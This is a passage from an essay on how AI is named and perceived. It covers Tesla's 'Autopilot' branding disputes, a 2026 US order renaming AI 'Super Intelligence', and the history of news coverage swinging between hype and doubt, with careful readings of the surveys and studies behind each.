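The random assignment shows that the name affected the answers, but not necessarily through its meaning. "Autopilot" was probably the most famous of the five names, and some drivers may have been remembering news stories about Tesla. Few of the drivers had used a Level 2 system, and the interviewers asked them what they thought was safe, not what they would do.

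IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a later survey of people who owned these cars. Super Cruise users were the most likely to think that switching the system on made an otherwise unsafe activity safe, and ProPILOT users were the least likely. The survey can't isolate the name's effect, because the groups also differed in other ways. Super Cruise's advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, its owners would have learned from driving the car that they could let go of the wheel, and the share of men varied between the groups.

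In March 2019 a Tesla went under a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing its driver. Investigators found that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. A fatal crash in California a year earlier was similar. These crashes show that people misused the system, but they don't show that a plainer name would have prevented this.

### What happened to the name?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted without waiting for an experiment on real driving. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a marketing sentence about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla later changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

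The California DMV announced on December 16, 2025 that it had adopted a judge's finding that both names were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

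Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licence, the California DMV confirmed on February 17 in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). By then, Tesla had also asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the department's order, according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla thinks the department never proved that consumers were misled. Teoh's survey is some evidence that "Autopilot" gave drivers in general the wrong idea, but it didn't test people who had read Tesla's website and manual before buying a car.

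Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla has since also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe to help get the system approved. The system now has the more modest name "Assisted Driving" there, according to Moon's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* (2026).

Buyers who want their money back face a harder task than the regulators did. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) describes an October 16 ruling in a lawsuit by California customers who say Tesla misled them into paying extra by claiming that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The appeals court ruled that thousands of buyers could not sue as a group because they couldn't show that every one of them had seen the claim before buying a car. It did not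 decide whether the claim was false.

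## What happened when the US government renamed AI?

Since September 29, 2026, US executive branch agencies have been under orders to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. The grander name came a few months after Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing.

### From a complaint to an executive order

Donald Trump objected to the word "artificial". In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the objection to July 2025, when Trump launched his administration's AI Action Plan and said he couldn't stand the name. "It's not artificial, it's genius," he said. That December, he tried out "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws.

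The idea became policy in ten days. On September 19, 2026, Trump opened a poll on his social network, Truth Social, whose options included "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that all US documents would switch to another name, "Super Intelligence", and that he hoped the rest of the world's would too. "Let's see if I have any power," he added. A State Department official then instructed American diplomats to change every reference in their documents, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the new name at the UN the next day.

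*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump held a second vote after the speech, asking his followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The result is poor evidence of what Americans want, because the voters were mostly people who follow Trump, and they couldn't vote to keep the old name.

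Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" the same day.

### What does the order require?

Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They must also "not acknowledge" the old terms, though it is unclear how an official would do that. On November 13, with flights grounded across the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be the cause. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, before addressing the question. Hendrix thought he might have been joking.

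The order has wide exemptions. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that agencies also have no deadline for switching, so an official web page that still uses "AI" doesn't violate the order.

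The order also does not change which systems the law covers. It gives Super Intelligence the same definition that an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), gives artificial intelligence. The statute covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

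That covers a lot of software, including bank loan-scoring formulas and spam filters, which predict whether a message is junk and decide which folder it goes in. Read loosely, the quoted words even fit a thermostat, the sort of feedback device that John McCarthy was partly trying to get away from when he chose the name "artificial intelligence."

### Do the stated reasons hold up?

The White House's reasons for the new name concern much more impressive systems than these. The order asserts that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used, and that the most advanced systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. Stanciuc reports that the accompanying fact sheet similarly objects to the old name for implying that the tools merely copy human thinking.

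The 1955 Dartmouth proposal already aimed at machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence and improve themselves, so the claim about what people once envisioned is wrong. Today's systems far exceed anything McCarthy and his colleagues built, but they do not exceed what the group hoped to build.

The claim about imitation is fair for a model that proves new theorems, but it doesn't justify renaming a spam filter. The White House based its argument on the best systems and then applied the new name to all of them, which worsens the old problem of using one term for very different technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for every kind of transport. Calling everything a "super vehicle" in that world would not help anyone choose between a bicycle and a bus.

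### Is there a new legal definition yet?

The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to send the president draft legislation that defines Super Intelligence and addresses whether to change the existing definition of AI. It isn't clear whether he met the deadline, since he could have delivered the draft privately. On December 6, Giella was still using the borrowed definition to explain what the order means by Super Intelligence.

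The draft could matter more than the renaming has so far. If it keeps the old scope, Congress would only be changing the label. But if it limits Super Intelligence to systems that outperform humans, most of what agencies now call SI would no longer qualify, and the law would need another name for everything else, which could be "artificial intelligence".

Wiley's lawyers expect the draft to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on September 23. He emphasised economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. A new definition could affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal work on AI standards, so the wording may change what the government regulates and funds.

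### One phrase with two meanings

AI researchers and companies were already using "superintelligence", usually to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field, though definitions vary. The order instead applies the name to any system that meets the statute's definition, however simple.

In print, the technical term is usually one word, while the president's is two capitalized words. The two sound the same, and writers mix up the spellings. Giella's headline uses the one-word form for Trump's rebrand. So does the summary of Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals.

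In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A bill that said only "No company may develop superintelligence" would illustrate the problem.

Under the technical meaning, the bill would stop companies from trying to build machines that outdo humans at nearly everything, but it would not affect email providers. The same wording would outlaw the next version of a spam filter, along with loan-scoring software and chatbots, if it were read with the order's meaning.

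Trump's use of the term can also be misread. On November 6, according to Inside the Suits, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". Under his own order's definition, he was endorsing a huge range of software, most of it fairly mundane. A reader who knows only the technical term would think he wanted machines smarter than any human. Someone could agree with both Trump and Sanders if they read the term as each man meant it.

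Trump sometimes seems to have both meanings in mind. On December 4 he called the technology "super", then said that "sometimes it might be too super", so people had to be a little careful. That worry is reasonable for a system that exceeds human abilities, but odd for most of what his order covers.

A competent bill would define its terms, so Congress is unlikely to ban spam filters by accident. Paperwork is more likely to cause trouble. Dickey warns that organisations may find "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies continue to use "AI". For example, a federal agency might ask a supplier of scheduling software that predicts which patients will miss appointments whether its product uses Super Intelligence. An employee who knows the technical term would answer no, even though the answer is yes under the order's definition.

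Writers can avoid this confusion by describing the technology they mean. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently doubted that humanity could keep control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Readers can tell from that description that he doesn't mean spam filters, whichever name the government uses.

### Who uses the new name?

Some technology executives adopted the new name at once. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and he wrote on X about "Super Intelligence (fka [formerly known as] AI)". Michael Dell used the new name in a product announcement the day after the order. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, had started calling data centers "super intelligence factories". When he slipped and said "AI" at the White House, he corrected himself, saying, "I am going to get good at this."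 Mark Zuckerberg used the term on Meta's earnings call, though Meta had used "superintelligence" in its branding long before Trump did.

This is weak evidence that the industry thinks the name is better. Company representatives who spoke anonymously to Lawler mostly described the change as a matter of politeness. Some said their firms supported it and planned to say "SI" with the federal government, while others didn't expect it to spread beyond that. A lobbyist quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) said insisting on "AI" "isn't a fight you need to pick".

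Trump has given companies reasons to respond politely to the new term. On October 8 he warned that the White House would consider anyone who refused to use it an "ENEMY", but he didn't say what the consequences would be. Later that month he asked when the *Wall Street Journal* would adopt the new term, and promised a ban on the old one in "all relevant documents". The order doesn't bind newspapers or companies.

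The federal name change doesn't bind the states either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on September 30 that keeps the term "artificial intelligence" in use at state agencies, whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that Congress would not call AI "SI" starting in 2027, except for advanced language models that are at or near superintelligence in the technical sense. Lieu can't control what his colleagues say, but Congress's choice matters more than a company's because Congress writes the statutes. If it keeps the old name, agencies will have to keep administering laws that say "AI" through documents that say "SI".

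Government agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. Inside the Suits checked the government's AI.gov site on October 2 and found "AI" 45 times and "Super Intelligence" nowhere. By October 29, the site's title was "SI.gov" and "AI" had disappeared from the text. The menu on the White House website had changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", but it still included a link labelled "AI.Gov".

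In December, Giella found both names on other official pages. The State Department describes Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including AXIS, short for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations".

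The White House has also applied the new name to earlier policies. Its fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order, and to the previous administration's "SI policies," but it keeps the title of America's AI Action Plan. Anyone searching the archives for the government's policies will need to try both names.

### Is it a better name?

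The complaint about the word "artificial" has some merit, and Herbert Simon shared it. Trump says the word makes the technology sound like a hoax. Lawler replies that polls suggest most Americans already believe AI is not a hoax and are worried for that reason. If so, the new name addresses a misconception that few people hold.

A better argument for "superintelligence" is that it conveys how capable the newest systems are. "Artificial intelligence" has covered everything from programs that played checkers to programs that solve open problems in mathematics, so someone who last paid attention ten years ago could easily underestimate today's systems. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that "superintelligence" reflects the industry's move towards more versatile systems and the direction of a revolution already under way.

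The linguist Tony Thorne (2026) asked ChatGPT which name it preferred and printed the answer in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*. A chatbot's preference matters little, but the answer contained a good objection, that the new term can make a prediction "sound like a description of an existing reality". Ronald Kline, the historian of cybernetics, told the news agency AFP that the new term means going beyond human intelligence rather than simulating it.

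By that standard, "Super Intelligence" is hype when it refers to a spam filter. It's more accurate for the best language models, which outperform nearly everyone at some tasks, but their scores in legal research show that they still fall well short of the technical definition.

The other objection is that the name will frighten people. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told AFP that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" seems "far more worrisome". He also said the White House is worried that opposition to AI and data centers could slow the economy and help China. If the aim is to calm people down, "super intelligence" is a strange replacement for a name with a bad reputation, because it already appears in warnings about losing control and in a senator's call for a ban.

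Dube's prediction is plausible but still a guess. Participants in the study by Shank and colleagues rated "an artificial intelligence" as more powerful but less good than "a software program", and adding "super" might strengthen both impressions. It might also sound like advertising and not frighten people.

### How could anyone find out?

The polls that reporters cited after the renaming don't show whether the new name makes people more worried or more trusting. YouGov asked people in late September which term was better, and Lawler reports that 53 percent chose "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent "super intelligence". Many respondents may have picked the term they knew, and others may have been giving their opinion of Trump.

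A Quinnipiac University poll reported by eNCA is even less useful for measuring the name's effect. In it, 25 percent of voters were satisfied with how Trump was approaching AI and 58 percent were dissatisfied. Voters could be dissatisfied because of data centers, jobs or safety, or because they dislike everything Trump does. To isolate the name's effect, a pollster would need a similar group of voters who were living through the same events but hadn't heard the name.

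Comparing polls from before and after September wouldn't isolate the effect of the new name, because too much else changed. If worry about AI rose in November, the cause might be the new name or the day every flight in the country stopped and reporters asked whether AI was responsible.

A polling company could test the effect of the name cheaply and fairly simply by randomly assigning half its respondents questions about "artificial intelligence" and the other half the same questions about "super intelligence". It could ask how worried they are, whether they would accept a data center nearby, and whether they would let such a system judge their loan application.

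The two groups might still imagine different machines, as people did in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, and some people will take "super intelligence" in its technical sense. So the pollster should run the test in two forms, one with only the name and one that adds a short description of a particular system, such as software that scores loan applicants. If the name increases worry only in the first form, it is probably changing what people picture. If it increases worry in both, it is also changing how they judge the same software.

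A rough formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / gap²

Here p is the share of people who are worried, and the gap is the smallest difference between the groups that the pollster wants to detect. With 16 in the formula, the poll has about an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If about half of people are worried, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 400 people per group. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes 1,600 per group.

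The pollster should also record which party people support. People who follow the news know whose idea the name was, so it might reassure Republicans and annoy Democrats. These effects could cancel out, and the overall result would show no difference even though the name had moved both groups. Detecting a 5-point difference between the name's effects on two equally large parties would take about four times as many people as detecting a 5-point effect overall.

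If people who read "super intelligence" were less worried than those who read "artificial intelligence", the White House would have evidence that its rebrand works, while more worry would mean Dube is right. Lawler guesses that AI "by any other name will likely seem as scary", and a large test would support him if it found that the name made almost no difference in either party.

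## How has news coverage moved between enthusiasm and dismissal?

Researchers who have counted news articles about AI found that the amount of coverage has risen and fallen a great deal, but that hope and worry have often risen together. This pattern is messier than the one people often describe, in which journalists get carried away by a new machine, feel cheated when it disappoints, and write off the whole field until the next one.

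### Electronic brains

In February 1946 the US War Department invited reporters to Philadelphia to see ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator it had funded during the war. Martin (1995) describes the demonstration in *ENIAC*. The mathematician Arthur Burks announced that he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button, and the machine finished before the reporters had looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds. The shell itself would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a person with a desk calculator needed about three days to do the same calculation.

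Newspapers exaggerated ENIAC's abilities, calling it a "magic brain", a "wizard" and a "man-made robot brain". Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles and sorted the words in their headlines into nouns that compared the machine with something, adjectives that described it and verbs that attributed actions to it. Recurring comparisons included "brain", "robot" and "human", and recurring qualities included intelligence and consciousness. This is an early but imprecise measurement of anthropomorphism in headlines, because Martin found the articles among papers from a later court case and assumed that they were typical.

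The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, described it in *Nature* as a "calculating machine", but the London *Times* covered his article under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Hartree wrote in to object, and the following week the paper printed his letter under the headline "A Misleading Term". British journalists continued to call computers brains.

The "electronic brain" metaphor frightened people as well as impressing them. Penn State describes a cartoon in which a boss shouts, "We don't pay you to think here, Morris!", because the office has an electronic brain for that. The computer industry eventually ran a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, to persuade people that the machines would not destroy their jobs.

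### The perceptron

On July 8, 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Reporters at the demonstration had seen an ordinary IBM computer learn, after fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

The computer was simulating a perceptron, a design by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A perceptron multiplies each signal from its sensors by an adjustable number and adds up the results. It then gives one of two answers, depending on whether the total is high enough. Training changes the numbers until the answers are right. Five days after the first report, the *Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" about the Mark I Perceptron, a room-size machine with 400 light sensors, according to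 Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

The second headline was much closer to the truth than the first report. The program did learn, and today's neural networks descend from this design. But nothing about sorting cards suggested that a perceptron would become conscious. That forecast came from the Navy, which was paying for the work, and the newspaper repeated it.

Scientists also made such claims themselves. *Imagining the thinking machine* (Natale and Ballatore, 2017) surveys about 1,800 articles published in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* between 1950 and 1975 and examines some 200 of them closely. Researchers in the field wrote a number of these, comparing computers with brains and treating current failures as problems that would be solved in time.

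The magazines published criticism of AI throughout the same period. Natale and Ballatore argue that this criticism helped keep the idea of a thinking machine alive, because a dispute attracts more attention than a claim nobody contests. If they are right, a sceptical article can add to the excitement about AI.

### What happened after the disappointments?

The most famous dismissal of AI is James Lighthill's 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He wrote that no part of the field had made discoveries that "produced the major impact that was then promised". The council published his report alongside other experts' views, and the BBC televised a debate between Lighthill and three defenders of AI, including John McCarthy and Donald Michie. The government still ended its support for AI research at most British universities.

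The speakers who warned in 1984 that the AI boom might collapse expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press and then to funders. Checking whether the press did become more pessimistic requires counting the pessimistic articles in past coverage.

Researchers usually study changes in news coverage through content analysis. They choose a set of articles and define categories, such as "optimistic about AI" or "worried about jobs". People or software then assign each article or paragraph to the categories, which is called coding. The researchers check how often different coders agree and count the results by year.

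*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured optimism and pessimism about AI in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. From more than 3 million articles, Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three online workers rated each paragraph from 1 (pessimistic) to 5 (optimistic) and marked any hopes or concerns it raised from a list. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above 3.

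The share of AI articles in the *Times* that complained about a lack of progress peaked in 1988. One such article described "setbacks stemming from its failure to live up to its promises". Coverage of AI then shrank to its lowest level in 1995. But over the thirty years, the paper published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. After the expert-systems boom, the *Times* seems to have mostly lost interest in AI rather than become pessimistic about it.

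Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, and the number of both optimistic and pessimistic articles grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI rose to more than three times its 1980s level, and articles about AI taking jobs also became more common.

These figures are rougher than they look. The workers agreed 70 percent of the time on whether a piece was optimistic or pessimistic, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. If 70 percent of pieces are optimistic and two people guess in that proportion, they will agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, of the time. A standard correction subtracts the luck:

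(0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

On this scale, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. A score near 0.3 is too low to trust the label on any one article, though many of the errors should cancel out over thousands of paragraphs. The tripling of fear about losing control is less certain because it is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and one worker's tick was enough to count as a mention. Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were mistakes. But they also found a similar rise in fear of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, so this fear probably did increase.

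Fast and Horvitz found that particular kinds of criticism became more common, but optimistic articles continued to outnumber pessimistic ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, oversimplifies this result when it describes a transition from largely optimistic coverage to more critical reporting.

### From AlphaGo to ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Fan Hui, a professional player it had beaten earlier, called one of its moves beautiful. Within days the South Korean government announced a fund for AI research worth about $860 million. Millions of people had watched AlphaGo play, so it was hard to deny that it could do what its makers said.

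British coverage two years later was largely about products. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, studied eight months of reporting in 2018. The outlets were the *Telegraph*, the *Mail*, the *Guardian*, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of *Wired*, according to Wolfson College, Cambridge's *Making Robots Public* (2019). Nearly 60 percent of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

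These counts alone don't prove that the coverage was too kind, since an article about a product launch can be scathing. But Brennen's team also read the articles closely, and the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* concludes that the articles often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI's value. The team thought the coverage led readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem".

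After ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, some journalists changed their minds quickly. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, wrote that Microsoft's new Bing, which ran on technology from OpenAI, had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. A week later, after a long conversation in which its chatbot professed to love him, he took that back and said he was deeply unsettled. He had moved from enthusiasm to alarm, not dismissal, because the chatbot was so fluent.

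The most recent large study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), covers English-language news from January 2022 to September 2024. Its sample includes 8,924 articles about AI from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, plus 4,000 articles that matched the search for "AI" but were mainly about something else. Piper and Pearman used two language models to label each article's tone and identify its moral, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it. The table gives the estimated share of articles with a negative tone.

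| Where the outlet is | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American news about AI was more negative than other regions' but more positive than North American news about other topics, so its negativity may partly reflect how news outlets there cover everything. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to draw a cautionary lesson, though the gap fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much, since urging caution will often make an article count as negative.

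People also checked a sample of the models' keywords and judged most of them relevant. But the two models often ranked different keywords highest, so the broad contrast between regions is more reliable than any finding about a particular word.

### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using the model to talking to an expert with a doctorate, but many users were disappointed. Some missed the previous model so much that OpenAI brought it back within days. *The New Yorker* ran an article titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

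Within the next fortnight, Altman said there was a bubble in AI, and a report with MIT's name on it said that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots, or trial projects, were failing. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies fell. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, noted that Altman had been talking about privately held start-ups, in which most of the sellers owned no shares. He thought investors were looking for reasons to sell, and took this as a sign that AI shares were indeed in a bubble.

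At the bottom of the same newsletter, after the doubts about the money, Kahn reported good news about the technology: GPT-5 had scored 97 percent on the US medical licensing exam, and another company's model had scored 100 percent.

### Where did the 95 percent come from?

The figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). NANDA is a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops technical standards for AI agents to work together. Its report says that 95 percent of organisations are "getting zero return" from generative AI, but the numbers behind this describe something else. They concern custom AI tools built for one task, and the report gives three percentages:

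- 60 percent of organisations had evaluated such tools.
- 20 percent had reached the pilot stage.
- 5 percent had put one into production.

Of every 100 organisations, then, 80 never ran a pilot, so they couldn't have had one fail. Of the 20 that did, 5 succeeded, or 25 percent. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the headline to saying that 95 percent of Tinder users have failing marriages, when most of them have never been on a date.

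The standard for success was also high. Users or executives had to believe that a tool had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profits, so a tool that only paid for itself would probably count as a failure. The 5 percent also excluded ordinary chatbots, although according to the report, about 83 percent of chatbot pilots led to adoption, and people at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work.

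The sample was small too. Early coverage, including Kahn's, mentioned interviews with 150 executives and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin found that the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and thinks the 5 percent probably comes from the interviews. If so, it represents two or three organisations. The 52 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent. The corrected figure of 25 percent is no more reliable, because it is based on about ten organisations that ran pilots.

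The report also gives deployment rates of about 67 percent for tools developed with outside partners and about 33 percent for tools built in-house. These rates don't fit either version. If they are right, the overall rate should lie between them, well above both 5 and 25 percent. The business professor Kevin Werbach, cited in LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025), complained that the report never explains how it reached 95 percent.

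Few reporters could have checked any of this when the story spread. According to Wiblin, the report wasn't publicly available then, and the link led to a form for requesting a copy. He also points out that the report came from people working on AI agents, and that it recommends agents, and NANDA by name, as the solution. Kahn had mentioned that incentive in August 2025, though he saw no sign that it had skewed the results. 80,000 Hours has its own view, that AI may soon become extremely powerful, but anyone can check the calculation.

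Ten weeks later the headlines reversed. *Is generative AI catastrophically failing or spectacularly succeeding?* (Romero, 2025) compares the 95 percent story with an October story about a report by the Wharton business school, which put the share of enterprises already getting a positive return at 75 percent. Companies had not changed much since August, but the two reports used different standards. A positive return is much easier to achieve than a marked and sustained effect from a custom tool. Both reports relied on what people at the companies said.

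### Danger, jobs and data centers

By 2026, a lot of prominent coverage was about what AI might do to people. Reporters wrote about public opposition to data centers and law firms' cuts to junior staff. One asked whether AI had grounded the country's flights, a question few journalists would have asked in 2016.

The same survey results can support opposite headlines about AI and jobs. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of people at companies, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, up from 32 percent a year before. But the share who now reported cuts was about half the share who had expected them a year earlier. The first finding could make a frightening story and the second a reassuring one, so a careful article would include both.

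These examples show what reporters were writing about, but not how common such articles were. Piper and Pearman's data end in September 2024, before most of these events.

The newer worries are also a different kind of criticism. An article from 1988 about AI's broken promises led readers to expect less from the technology, while an article about AI replacing junior lawyers leads them to expect more from it and to dislike the prospect. Content analysis that only rates articles from negative to positive counts both as negative, so a chart of "negative coverage" could rise while journalists became more convinced that the technology works.

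### Does coverage really oscillate?

The amount of news coverage AI receives has risen and fallen. In the *New York Times*, it fell for years after 1987 and rose steeply from 2009. Claims that AI is failing also come in bursts, as they did in 1988 and August 2025. The evidence that journalists as a group go from believing in AI to dismissing it and back is much weaker.

The impression that news coverage has turned against AI probably comes partly from volume. If a newspaper publishes 20 hopeful articles about AI and 10 worried ones in one year, and 200 hopeful and 100 worried ones a few years later, the proportions haven't changed. But a reader who remembers the worried articles will see ten times as many and may decide that the paper has turned against AI. Fast and Horvitz found roughly this pattern in coverage after 2009.

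Another part of the apparent swing comes from treating different journalists' views as if one person held them. The two headlines that Romero compares came from separate newsrooms, *Fortune* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which were reporting on separate studies. Roose did change his mind, but he moved from delight to alarm rather than dismissal.

Chinese state-aligned media have swung little between enthusiasm and dismissal. A study summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that they consistently expressed pride and optimism about AI and hardly mentioned its risks.

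A better test would follow the same outlets for decades and code how capable an article makes AI sound separately from whether it treats that capability as good or bad. Fast and Horvitz came closest, since they counted "lack of progress" and "loss of control" as separate concerns. Over the thirty years they studied, complaints about slow progress became less common, despite a late rise, while fear of losing control grew.

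### Can advice to journalists help?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) offer the best-known guidance in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*. They analysed more than 50 articles from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat and listed recurring mistakes, including illustrating software with pictures of robots, repeating phrases from press releases, treating company spokespeople as neutral and leaving the limitations until the end.

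Their first example is a 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, a product for marking homework. The article said that the auto-grader "teaches itself how to score", but the software compared students' answers with correct answers that people had entered. It also cited a study as evidence for machine learning in teaching, though the study never mentions machine learning. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduces the checklist, counts 19 problems in the article and adds that Bakpax shut down in May 2022.

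In another example from the same year, CNN reported that AI may be as good as medical specialists at diagnosing disease. The review it was reporting on found that fewer than 1 percent of the papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert told CNN that the real story was how shoddy the testing was, but CNN put this near the end of the report. The picture at the top showed a robot arm shaking hands with a person, although the tools only looked for patterns in medical images.

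The checklist is much better at catching hype than dismissal, and parts of it are out of date. One of its examples of an unjustified claim is a 2021 prediction in the *New York Times* that clumsy chatbots would become truly conversational, which they did soon afterwards. The article did give too little evidence, but a reader who therefore expected little from chatbots would have been badly wrong. The checklist also warns against comparing AI with electricity uncritically. Three years later Narayanan and Kapoor made the comparison themselves, but they supported it with an argument, which their rule allows.

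Two of the eighteen warnings apply equally well to bad news. One is against misreporting a study's findings, and the other is against giving numbers without their uncertainty. Either would have given an editor a reason to hold back the 95 percent story.

There is little sign so far that the advice changes what journalists publish. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for teaching journalists, reprints the whole checklist, so it has reached some classrooms. To measure its effect, researchers would have to code and compare articles by reporters trained with the checklist and by similar reporters who weren't. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru had a simpler complaint. She wondered why reporters cover each "AI summer" without checking their own archives to see what they wrote decades ago. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, largely agreed. The *New York Times*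 archive, for example, includes the report on the Navy computer that was expected to become conscious.

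## Who gains from overstating or understating AI?

In 1958, the US Navy, which was paying for research on the perceptron, told reporters to expect a conscious computer. Sponsors want impressive results to show for their money, and founders and investors have similar reasons to exaggerate. Some critics and professions have reasons to play AI down, as do some companies that fear regulation. Such a motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

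### How can a promise help to make itself true?

An engineer who convinces people that a machine is possible may get the money to build it. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how this happens. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises matter especially before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show what it is worth. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) took a similar view in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. As *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises it, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely that somebody will fulfil the promise.

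Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, had described the process in 1993 as a cycle of promises and requirements. Language models are a good example:

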